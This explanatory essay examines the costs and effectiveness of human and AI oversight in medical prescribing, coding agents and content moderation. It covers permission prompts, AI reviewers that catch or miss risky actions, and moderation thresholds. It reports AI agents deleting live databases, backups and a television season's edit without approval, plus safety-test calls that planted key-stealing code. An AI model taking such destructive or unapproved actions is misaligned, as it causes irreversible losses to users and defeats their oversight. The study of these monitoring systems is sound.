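Utah is being more careful with an AI that prescribes acne treatments. The state lets software from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions from a short list of creams and other topical treatments, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). Although the stakes are fairly low, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before they get the drug. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews decisions after the prescriptions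 are issued, and after that checks a weekly sample.

By the formula for clean audits, even 500 reviews can't rule out rare errors:

| Prescriptions reviewed with no errors found | Error rate ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | Above about 3% |
| 500 | Above about 0.6% |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% |

If the AI makes one error in every 1,000 prescriptions, there is a 61% chance that the first 500 contain none. Finding no errors in 500 reviews may be good enough for a cream that irritates the skin, but it would be weak evidence that the AI can safely prescribe a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000.

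The overall error rate can also hide a problem in a small group of patients. Some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy. If 2% of patients are pregnant, the first 500 include about ten. Even if the AI makes no errors with those ten, its error rate for pregnant patients could be as high as 26%. Utah could address this cheaply by having a physician approve every prescription for a patient who is or might be pregnant, however well the AI does with everyone else.

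Weekly samples are more likely to reveal a large change than a small one. Suppose the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week. If an update raises the error rate to 5%, a week's sample has a 64% chance of including an error. If the rate rises to only 1%, the chance is 18%, and an error would take between five and six weeks on average to appear.

Medicare plans to exempt some doctors from WISeR review on much less evidence. According to National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026), a doctor qualifies by submitting at least ten requests and having the companies approve 90% of them. A doctor whose requests deserve approval only 70% of the time has a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten approved. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* gives a threshold of 80% for Washington State and a one-year term for the exemption. Medicare could use a few spot checks during that year to find out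 which exempt doctors had been lucky.

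## Software agents

Many programmers let their AI agents act without asking permission, because an agent may ask hundreds of times in an afternoon and work stalls unless the programmer answers each request within seconds. A doctor, by comparison, can wait a few days for Medicare to answer a request.

### What happens to a tool call

A software agent acts through tool calls. Each call uses a tool once, for example to read a file, run a command or send a message. The program that runs the agent either carries out the call, blocks it, or shows the user a permission prompt and waits.

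Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in a web shop. The agent reads the code, which coding tools typically allow without approval. When it tries to edit a file, a prompt shows her the change. She can approve that one edit, or choose "don't ask again", which puts edits on an allowed list. If she switches on auto-approve, the agent runs every later command without a prompt. Afterwards, she or a colleague can still read the new code before it goes live.

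Many tools also keep the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and ask the user for approval only when the agent needs something outside it. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, one setting controls what the agent can technically do and another controls when it has to ask.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes how its coding agent, Claude Code, can replace most permission prompts with checks by a second AI. File reads and most actions on the user's allowed list skip the check. Edits inside the project folder also skip it, because the user can review and undo them later. The second AI checks the remaining actions, such as commands and web requests, and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and asks the user.

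### The price of 300 approvals

If an agent needs approval for 300 actions and a programmer spends ten seconds on each, approving them takes 50 minutes. At $60 an hour, that costs $50, or about 17 cents per action.

Suppose a task would take a programmer 90 minutes by hand but 40 minutes with an agent, including her instructions and a final read of the code. Approving the agent's actions as it works would take up the 50 minutes she would have saved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a programmer who complained that approval prompts defeat the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

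Sandboxing cut the number of approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%, according to an Anthropic figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A cut of that size would reduce the 300 approvals to 48, which would take eight minutes at ten seconds each. The same paper notes that most approval prompts in current products show only the raw command on a single line, so ten seconds may not be enough to work out what the command would do.

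### How much people let agents do alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest study of how people oversee agents in real use. It draws on whole sessions of Claude Code and on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic can see each of these calls but can't reliably connect it with the rest of its session.

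In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then got somewhat shorter.

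The customers' agents gave these results:

| | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| Some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval | 80% |
| A person involved in some way, all tasks | 73% |
| A person involved, minimal-complexity tasks | 87% |
| A person involved, high-complexity tasks | 67% |
| Irreversible action | 0.8% |

The fall from 87% to 67% is weak evidence that riskier tasks get less oversight, because complexity is a poor measure of stakes. Writing a compiler is very complex, yet a mistake in a first draft does little harm. Deleting a company's customer records can take one simple command. Anthropic's explanation for the fall is that approving each step is harder when there are many, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

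The labels are also uncertain, because Claude assigned them. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes found a person where there was none. The true share of calls with a person involved is therefore probably below 73%. Even where a person was involved, they may only have written the original request and never looked at the call. However, customers may review the agent's work later, in systems Anthropic can't see.

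Anthropic also had Claude score groups of similar calls for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. Sending meeting reminders scored 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Few groups scored high on both, which counts somewhat against the hypothesis. The riskiest example, planting hidden code to steal access keys, did score 8.0 for autonomy, but Anthropic believes many such calls come from safety tests in which nothing real is at stake.

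A more useful figure would be the share of irreversible calls with no person involved. About 8,000 calls in the sample appeared irreversible, and about 270,000 appeared to have no person involved. If irreversible calls were as likely as the others to have no person involved, about 2,200 of them had none, but the published percentages allow any number from zero to 8,000.

### From approving to watching

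Anthropic argues that experienced users still oversee their agents, but have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. Their interruptions support this, since users who had stopped paying attention would probably interrupt less often.

But people interrupt agents for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. If the 32% share also holds for experienced users, they supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns, and in some of those they are only adding information they forgot to give.

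Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and they probably weren't typical users even when they started. The auto-approve figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day.

Among Anthropic's employees, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Under the checking rule, people should check less as the error rate falls, as long as the stakes stay the same.

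Watching an agent works well for code edits, which a programmer can undo, but badly for fast, permanent actions. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes how Claude Code allegedly wiped out a developer's work. At that rate, someone who stopped the agent after ten seconds would already have lost more than 4,000 files.

### How well people answer the prompts

Later data suggest that having users approve each action often doesn't work well either. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they do object when they have something substantial to read.

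To measure directly how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's AI check blocked 89% of the same commands.

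A person reviewing commands after the AI check adds little. The AI allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of them (5%). They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's.

These results allow a rough estimate of when prompts are worthwhile. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, asking a person about a request costs 17 cents, and the user bears the whole loss. With no AI check, asking about every request pays for itself if a harmful action costs more than about $1,200 on average. If an AI check comes first, the average cost must be above about $29,000. Deleting a company's live database could easily cost that much, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to such systems.

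Anthropic sells the product it tested, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose. People may be more careful with their own files. In a survey of 107 software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, they review more closely when the stakes are higher, contrary to the hypothesis. But only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, and people tend to overestimate their own diligence.

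Letting users write rules in advance may not solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with 113 people supervising a simulated day of agent actions. According to Salerno and colleagues, users' own rules blocked less overreach than case-by-case approval or an AI reviewer. Users set most of the rules to "ask", and when the agent asked, they explicitly approved most of the overreach.

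### When an AI answers instead

OpenAI introduced a similar AI reviewer for Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Without the AI reviewer, the other 720 would have interrupted a person, taking two hours in total at ten seconds each. The reviewer approved 713 and rejected seven. After four of the rejections, the agent found a safer way to continue, so only three actions needed a person's attention.

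The share of actions that a human reviewed at the time therefore fell from 7.2% to 0.03%. Each review may have become more thorough, though, because someone who gets three prompts instead of 720 can spend several minutes on each. A much larger share of the actions she sees is also likely to be dangerous, which should help her notice the danger.

Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent prompts also weaken security, because annoyed users turn off the sandbox or put very broad commands on the allowed list. Anthropic's data support this, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. In those sessions, an AI reviewer would add a check where there was none.

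AI reviewers still make mistakes. OpenAI's reviewer missed about 10% of artificial cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. An earlier version of Anthropic's missed 17% of 52 real cases. With so few cases, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. OpenAI warns that its reviewer can't guarantee security and doesn't review what an agent does inside the sandbox.

Since August 14, 2026, the AI check has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that the check would become the default in most of its other Claude apps. Users who want to approve each action themselves now have to choose that setting.

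### Reviewing the code afterwards

A person can review the code an agent produced even if no one approved its individual steps. Programmers usually submit changes as a pull request, a proposal to add code to a shared project. A reviewer can comment, ask for corrections, or approve the change so that someone can merge it. One careful 20-minute review can cover the lasting effect of dozens of edits and takes much less time than approving each one.

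The volume of AI-written code makes human review harder. In early 2026, developers at more than 500 organizations estimated that AI wrote about 30% of their merged code, according to *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*, a survey by DX, a company that measures developers' productivity. DX's report on the next quarter, *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*, described much larger pull requests, which take longer to read. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

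Estimates of how much agent-written code people review vary widely. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found a sharp improvement in public projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, which tracks more established projects there, found much less review in mid-2026. *On Autopilot?* (2026) looked at code that people wrote with AI for parts of a project where they had no recorded earlier work.

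| Merged pull requests | Share without human review |
|---|---|
| Agents, mid-2025 (Agarwal and colleagues) | Over 50% |
| Agents, early 2026 (Agarwal and colleagues) | Near the human-written rate of 14% |
| Agents, May–June 2026 (Amplifying) | 44.3% of 230 |
| Agents, July–August 2026 (Amplifying) | 54.5% of 268 |
| People using AI on code they hadn't worked on (*On Autopilot?*) | About 80% had no explicit review |

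Agarwal and colleagues found that in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had run the agent. The equivalent figure for human-written code was 21.5%. These figures come from different projects. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less otherwise. A developer may also read the agent's work without leaving a record on GitHub.

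Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, show that the measured rate of human review depends heavily on which projects are counted. Of 33,596 pull requests by agents, 61.4% had no recorded review, and AI alone reviewed most of the rest. People took part in reviewing only 16%. But in projects that also had human-written pull requests in the sample, people took part in reviewing 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of human-written ones. Much of the apparent neglect of AI code may therefore reflect projects where little code of any kind is reviewed.

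Reviews may also become less thorough with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in 2025. Between the first and second half of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on specific lines by the end than at the start. The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. But the reviewers who became more lenient also cut their comments the most, which Yu and colleagues see as a sign of habit.

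Companies may be stricter about AI code than public projects are. Dev Interrupted's *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code* reports that AI-assisted pull requests were less than half as likely to be merged as human-written ones, based on data from LinearB, a firm that sells tools to software teams. Either reviewers reject more AI code or developers abandon more of it.

None of these figures separates a change to a payment system from a change to a help page, so they don't show whether riskier code gets less review. *On Autopilot?* comes closest. Among people who wrote code without AI, those new to that part of a project got the most feedback, but among people who used AI, newcomers got the least, although they were probably the least able to spot the AI's mistakes. By contrast, Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who reviews riskier work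 more closely, letting the AI check approve all his coding but looking at each item himself when the work affects other teams.

### Deleted databases and a lost television season

Code review comes too late if the agent has already deleted something. Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that in April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. In *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, Smith (2026) identified the company as the startup PocketOS and wrote that the backups were deleted too. Apparently no person approved the deletion.

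In July, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026). The developer had given the agent unrestricted rights, so it didn't need anyone's permission to delete the database.

In October, an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a season of a Swedish reality competition, weeks before its release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reported the loss of months of work. The agent had unsupervised access to the production server, and the backups failed.

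*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was permanent, although users usually noticed it immediately. People are more likely to publish a dramatic loss than a minor one, so permanent damage is probably less common in everyday use.

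Auto-approve was a contributing factor in 80 of the 290 reports (28%). That is close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start with checks bypassed, so the reports don't establish that auto-approve makes losses more likely. The comparison is crude because the reports cover 13 tools and often include little detail about the settings.

The economics differ from those of insurance refusals when a freelance programmer turns off the approval prompts, because she usually loses her own files if something goes wrong. If she still skips the checks, it is probably because they take too long, they rarely find anything, or she underestimates the danger. An employee is closer to the worker in Huang and colleagues' model, since she saves the 50 minutes but her employer loses the database if something goes wrong.

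A narrower check could take very little time. If a tool required human approval only before permanent deletions outside a sandbox, and those made up one action in 1,000, the programmer whose tasks each involve 300 actions would see a prompt about once every three tasks. She could spend five minutes on each prompt and use a thirtieth of the time that approving everything takes.

### Agents that shop and send email

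Consumer agents create the same problem for people who have no colleague to review the work. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026. They can schedule meetings and arrange travel, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

OpenAI requires users to approve every purchase an agent makes for them. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) describes the payment feature, which began in November with US subscribers to the ChatGPT Pro plan. The app asks the user to look over the items and the total, pick a card, and then pass an identity check, for example by scanning her face or finger. The check confirms that the right person approved the purchase, but that person may not have read the order.

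Asking a user to approve an agent's purchase costs little compared with the losses it prevents. If she values her time at $20 an hour, spending 15 seconds reviewing a $40 order costs her about eight cents. If 1% of orders are wrong, she catches 80% of those, and a wrong order wastes the full $40, the review saves an average of 32 cents. She also sees far fewer prompts than a programmer does, so she is less likely to approve them out of habit.

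Oversight may become harder as people delegate more to agents. Bonifacic (2026), in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, reported that one user would soon be able to control several Dots, and OpenAI expects users to let them do more of the purchasing over time. If five agents each ask for ten approvals a day, the user has to answer 50 requests, and nobody else will catch what she misses.

Checking an agent's email can take most of the time the user hoped to save. If the agent drafts 30 messages a day and each takes a minute to read, she spends half an hour on them. An error can also hurt someone else, for example if the agent forwards a friend's medical news to the wrong group. A $50 spending limit would cap the loss from an unapproved purchase, but no similar limit can cap the harm from a message someone has already read. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58.9% of software practitioners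 said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information.

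## Content moderation

A post can do harm before anyone takes it down. Social media companies could prevent this only by reviewing posts before publication, but there are far too many for people to review. People produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram every quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If the figure is 200 billion and each review takes one minute, Meta would need about 4.5 million reviewers working every day to see it all.

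Software makes most moderation decisions, and platforms choose which ones a person also reviews. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026) says many platforms rapidly adopted automated moderation at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. EFF argued then that it should be temporary, but it has become permanent.

### From a score to a decision

When someone posts a photo with a caption, a classifier (software that sorts items into categories) typically gives the post a score between 0 and 1 for each type of violation, such as spam, nudity or threats. If the scores are accurate, about 30% of the posts that score 0.3 for threats contain threats.

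The platform sets two thresholds. It removes posts that score above the upper one and leaves up posts that score below the lower one. It refers posts in the middle band to a moderator. A report from another user can also send a low-scoring post to a moderator. If the platform removes the post, its author can appeal.

Suppose a network receives a million posts a day, of which 10,000 break its rules:

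| Score | Posts | Break the rules | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 5,100 | 5,000 | 100 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| 0.20 to 0.50 | 3,000 | 900 | 2,100 |
| Below 0.20 | 986,900 | 600 | 986,300 |

A review costs 50 cents. Moderators remove 90% of the violations they see, and wrongly remove 5% of the harmless posts. The network could set its thresholds in several ways:

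| Removed automatically | Sent to a moderator | Daily cost of review | Violations left up | Harmless posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 0.50 to 0.95 | $2,500 | 1,850 | 175 |
| 0.80 or more | 0.50 to 0.80 | $1,250 | 1,650 | 650 |
| 0.95 or more | 0.20 to 0.95 | $4,000 | 1,040 | 280 |
| 0.50 or more | None | $0 | 1,500 | 1,600 |

Lowering the upper threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 halves the cost of review. It also leaves up 200 fewer violations, which moderators would have missed. But it removes 475 more harmless posts each day, and most of that harm falls on the people who posted them. A network that considered only its own costs and the violations left up would rather have no moderators than set the threshold at 0.95.

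Lowering the bottom of the middle band from 0.50 to 0.20 costs $1,500 a day and removes 810 more violations, or $1.85 each. Reviewing everything below 0.20 as well, however, would cost about $493,000 a day and find 540 violations, at more than $900 each. If moderators wrongly removed even one in 1,000 of the harmless posts below 0.20, they would take down more harmless posts than violations.

A post's score is the error rate for leaving it up, so the checking rule gives the lower threshold. If a violation that stays up costs the network $1, a 50-cent review that catches 90% of violations saves more than it costs at scores above 0.56. If a death threat that stays up would cost $100, the network should review any post that scores above about 0.006 for threats.

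The upper threshold depends on what a wrongful removal costs the network. If it costs $10, a 50-cent review is worth paying for until the score reaches about 0.95, ignoring the violations that moderators would leave up by mistake. If it costs $2, automatic removal becomes cheaper than review at about 0.74.

### Three and a half million decisions a day

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to explain their moderation decisions to the users affected and to file each explanation in a public database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers all 630.27 million decisions that eight large platforms filed in the second half of 2025. Reviewing them at one minute each would take about 7,100 eight-hour shifts a day, and the six-month total would be $315 million if each review cost 50 cents. Reviewing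 the posts that the platforms examined and left up would add to both figures.

Platforms also have to publish summary reports. The formats varied until the EU introduced a common template, and the first reports using it came out in early 2026. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026), it is now easy to compare platforms and check the reports against the database.

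Trujillo and colleagues did that check and found large conflicts. The table compares the decisions platforms made on their own initiative to enforce their terms of service, and gives the accuracy each company reported for its automated moderation. Precision is the share of the software's removals that were correct, and recall is the share of violations it found.

| Platform | Decisions in the database | Decisions in the company's report | Precision | Recall |
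|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million | 98% | 94% |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million | 96% | 93% |
| YouTube, ads | 49.0 million | 48.3 million | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.2 million | 30.0 million | 86% | 0.15% |
| X | None | 20.9 million | 99.8% | 99% |
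| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million | 94% | 95% |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million | 98% | 87% |

The reports add up to about 794 million decisions, 27% more than the database records. At one minute each, reviewing that many decisions would take almost 9,000 shifts a day.

Facebook's figures mean that for every 100 violations, its software removes 52, misses 48, and takes down about two harmless posts by mistake. Facebook also reported an accuracy of 100%, after rounding. Accuracy counts every harmless post left up as a success, so when violations are rare, even software that removed nothing would score close to 100%. YouTube's recall of 0.15% for users' content is so low that YouTube probably measured something different from the other companies.

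### Why the figures conflict

The share of decisions that software makes alone is just as hard to establish. In the database, TikTok marks 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram mark none that way, although their reports describe extensive automated moderation. Pinterest marks 99% as partly automated, but its own report states that software makes nearly all of them alone. X marks nearly all of its decisions as manual, which Trujillo and colleagues find implausible because X made practically all of them on the day the content appeared.

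Trujillo and colleagues attribute part of the conflict to the word "automated", which companies interpret differently. If a person judges a photo and software then deletes 1,000 copies of it, one company might call those deletions partly automated and another fully automated. Some companies also seem to handle their database entries and their reports separately. X submits only decisions about illegal content to the database, and its entries are poor, yet its report is among the most complete. The researchers suspect that separate teams produce the entries and the report.

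TikTok's figures on automation are relatively consistent and the most recent. Social Media Today (2026) reported in August that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. If precision stayed at the 97.6% that TikTok reported for the previous six months, its software wrongly removed about 2.3 million uploads, or 13,000 a day.

TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU, compared with 6,354 in October 2024. People took part in about six million of the removals, or only about 13 per moderator per working day. Moderators therefore probably spend most of their time on posts they leave up, appeals, or other work that the removal figures don't count.

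### Who appeals, and who wins

Users in the EU appealed 165 million moderation decisions in two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

As with appeals against insurers' refusals, a 30% reversal rate on appeal doesn't mean 30% of all decisions were wrong. Suppose two platforms each remove 1,000 posts, receive 100 appeals and reverse 30. On the first, 50 removals were wrong, and users appealed 30 of those and 70 of the 950 correct ones. On the second, 300 removals were wrong, and users appealed one in ten removals, right or wrong. The reversal rate is 30% on both platforms, but the error rate is 5% on the first and 30% on the second.

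The number of reversals gives a rough minimum for the error rate. Almost 50 million reversals over two years is about 12 million every six months, or 2% of the 630 million decisions in the database. If most reversals came from these eight platforms and corrected real mistakes, at least about 2% of decisions were wrong. The true share is higher if many users with a good case never appealed.

The DSA lets platforms use software to remove a post that nobody has looked at, but they must decide appeals under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. The law sets no minimum time for an appeal, so the human part of it can be very brief. In a preliminary finding, the Commission concluded that Meta's systems for reporting illegal content and challenging decisions don't meet the law's requirements, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that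 TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. The largest published sample of such cases is in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*. The centre's staff reviewed the content in nearly 3,000 disputes and disagreed with the platform in 59%. They disagreed more often about posts the platform had left up (63%) than those it had removed (52%). These cases are even less typical than ordinary appeals, since the users cared enough to take the dispute outside the platform. Decisions took 65 days on average, and platforms don't have to follow them.

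### Meta's switch to language models

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would move much of its moderation to more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on the outside firms that employ many of its moderators. In early tests, the new systems found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.

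In June the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's human review requests. Meta planned to have AI handle 90% of moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). People familiar with the plan expected it to save billions of dollars a year. Meta denied that cost was the motive and pointed to tests in which the models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations.

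A 13% reduction in errors is modest. If moderators decide 5% of cases wrongly, the models would get about 4.4% wrong. Costs would probably fall by much more, so Meta would have a strong financial reason to switch even if the models were only as accurate as people.

An insider quoted in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* said the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Meta rejects the criticism. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares each system with its most experienced reviewers before using it and keeps measuring the system's performance afterwards.

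Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works. Meta reports that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram, but this is a share of everything people post, not of what Meta removes. If people post 200 billion items in a quarter, 0.1% is 200 million. Late in 2025 a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for what Meta calls a very brief period.

Meta also has people label a sample of content to estimate how much it misses. The estimate depends on these labelers, and when Meta changed how it trained them, the estimated share of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, without any clear sign that users were posting more of it. Meta plans to use AI in this measurement too. If the models that moderate posts and the models that measure the results miss the same violations, the estimate would not include them.

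Meta says that people will still make the highest-risk decisions, such as reports to law enforcement and the final decision on appeals against account bans.

### Harm to the people who check

Moderators see photos and videos of murder, torture and child abuse, and some develop lasting psychological conditions. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that Meta removed more than 20 million posts for violent and graphic content in the second quarter of 2025, although AI probably caught most of them before they reached users.

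This harm is part of the cost of a review. The settlement covered about 11,250 people and averaged roughly $4,600 each before legal fees. If a moderator reviews 400 posts a day for a year, or 100,000 posts, the payment adds less than five cents to the 50-cent cost of each review.

The full harm could be much larger, and it comes mainly from the worst content. Suppose one moderator in ten develops a condition that does $100,000 of harm in treatment, lost income and suffering, an average of $10,000 per moderator. If each moderator sees 100,000 posts and the 10,000 graphic ones cause all the harm, each graphic post does an average of $1 of harm, twice the price of reviewing it. Posts in high-stakes categories such as child abuse and violence are therefore some of the most expensive to check, even when each check takes only a minute.

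A platform that hires moderators through outside firms may pay little of the cost of the harm that graphic content does to them. It then has a reason to use people for more graphic reviews than it would if it paid the full cost. Replacing people with software for these reviews can be an improvement even if the software is no more accurate. Meta gives repetitive graphic reviews as an example of work it wants AI to take over. But if software handles the easy cases, the remaining moderators may see a higher proportion of disturbing ones.

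### More attention than spam, in most cases

Platforms can delete most spam without a human check, because a wrongly deleted advertisement does little harm. Several companies reserve human review for more serious cases. Snapchat has people review every notice from "trusted flaggers", expert organizations that the EU authorizes to report illegal content. According to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the company's most specialized reviewers handle highly sensitive content related to journalism and activism.

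Legal risk also leads platforms to have people review content. In the first half of 2025, YouTube received 741,820 notices of allegedly illegal content in the EU. It processed 221,631 of them (30%) with no human involvement and the other 70% with at least some, according to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). Copyright accounted for 57% of the notices, while only 43 notices concerned child sexual abuse. An illegally copied song does far less harm than a threat or an abuse video, but the copyright owner can sue, and a platform that ignores a valid notice can lose its legal protection.

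### Child-abuse reports

In the last quarter of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse that passes them to the police. Meta's total doesn't show how many of these reports a person reviewed before they were sent, and its promise to keep people involved in reports to law enforcement may not cover all of them.

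For many reports, a new human check would add little. Over two million concerned shared or re-shared images and videos. When software recognizes an exact copy of an image that a person has already judged, showing it to another moderator mostly causes more distress. The other 660,000 or so require more judgment because they concerned inappropriate interactions with children, such as an adult asking a child for photos. Spending ten minutes on each would take 110,000 hours a quarter, or about $2.8 million at $25 an hour. That is a small sum for Meta when an error can leave a child in danger or put an innocent person under investigation.

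Skipping the check can also shift work to the police. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that police needed a warrant to open images that Google had reported without an employee viewing them. Other appeals courts are split on this question. Where the rule applies, investigators can spend hours getting a warrant because the platform skipped a review that would have taken a minute.

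A human check doesn't always prevent a false report. In 2022 The New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the photos, and its reviewers looked at them but didn't notice a medical problem. The company reported him and closed his account. The police cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account.

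### Account bans

Losing an account can cut someone off from friends, old photos and sometimes an income. Meta has people make the final decision on appeals against bans, which is more human review than a deleted comment is likely to get. But that review happens only after the ban, and only if the user appeals.

An earlier check could be worthwhile for established accounts. Suppose 5% of bans on such accounts are wrong, a ten-minute review costs $4 and catches 80% of the mistakes, and a wrongful ban costs the user $500. Each review prevents an average of $20 of harm to users. If the platform loses only $20 in advertising when it loses a user, the review saves it an average of 80 cents, so it has little reason to spend the $4. Reviewing bans on accounts newly opened to send spam would waste money.

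Independent review of bans barely works. Users sent Appeals Centre Europe more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, and over 5,000 were eligible. The centre asks the platform for the last post that led to the ban, but platforms usually can't or won't provide it. By the end of March 2026, staff had reviewed the content in fewer than 150 cases, and they disagreed with the platform in 35% of those. When a platform sends nothing, the centre rules for the user by default, but the platform can ignore the ruling and keep the account closed.

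### Languages with few moderators

Moderators can't judge a threat in a language they don't understand. Euronews (2024) reported that TikTok had 634 moderators for French, six for Estonian, and none for Maltese or Irish. Six people each working 40 hours a week can keep only one or two on duty around the clock. The number of German-language moderators fell from 837 to 597 in a year, while the number reviewing profiles and photos, which requires no particular language, rose from 413 to 1,508.

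Moderation errors are most dangerous where posts can set off violence. In Myanmar, the military and its supporters used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya minority before and during the mass killings of 2017. Reuters reported in 2018 that only two people reviewing posts for Facebook in early 2015 spoke Burmese. Facebook later accepted that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence. In this case, a very dangerous kind of error got far less human attention than routine errors in English.

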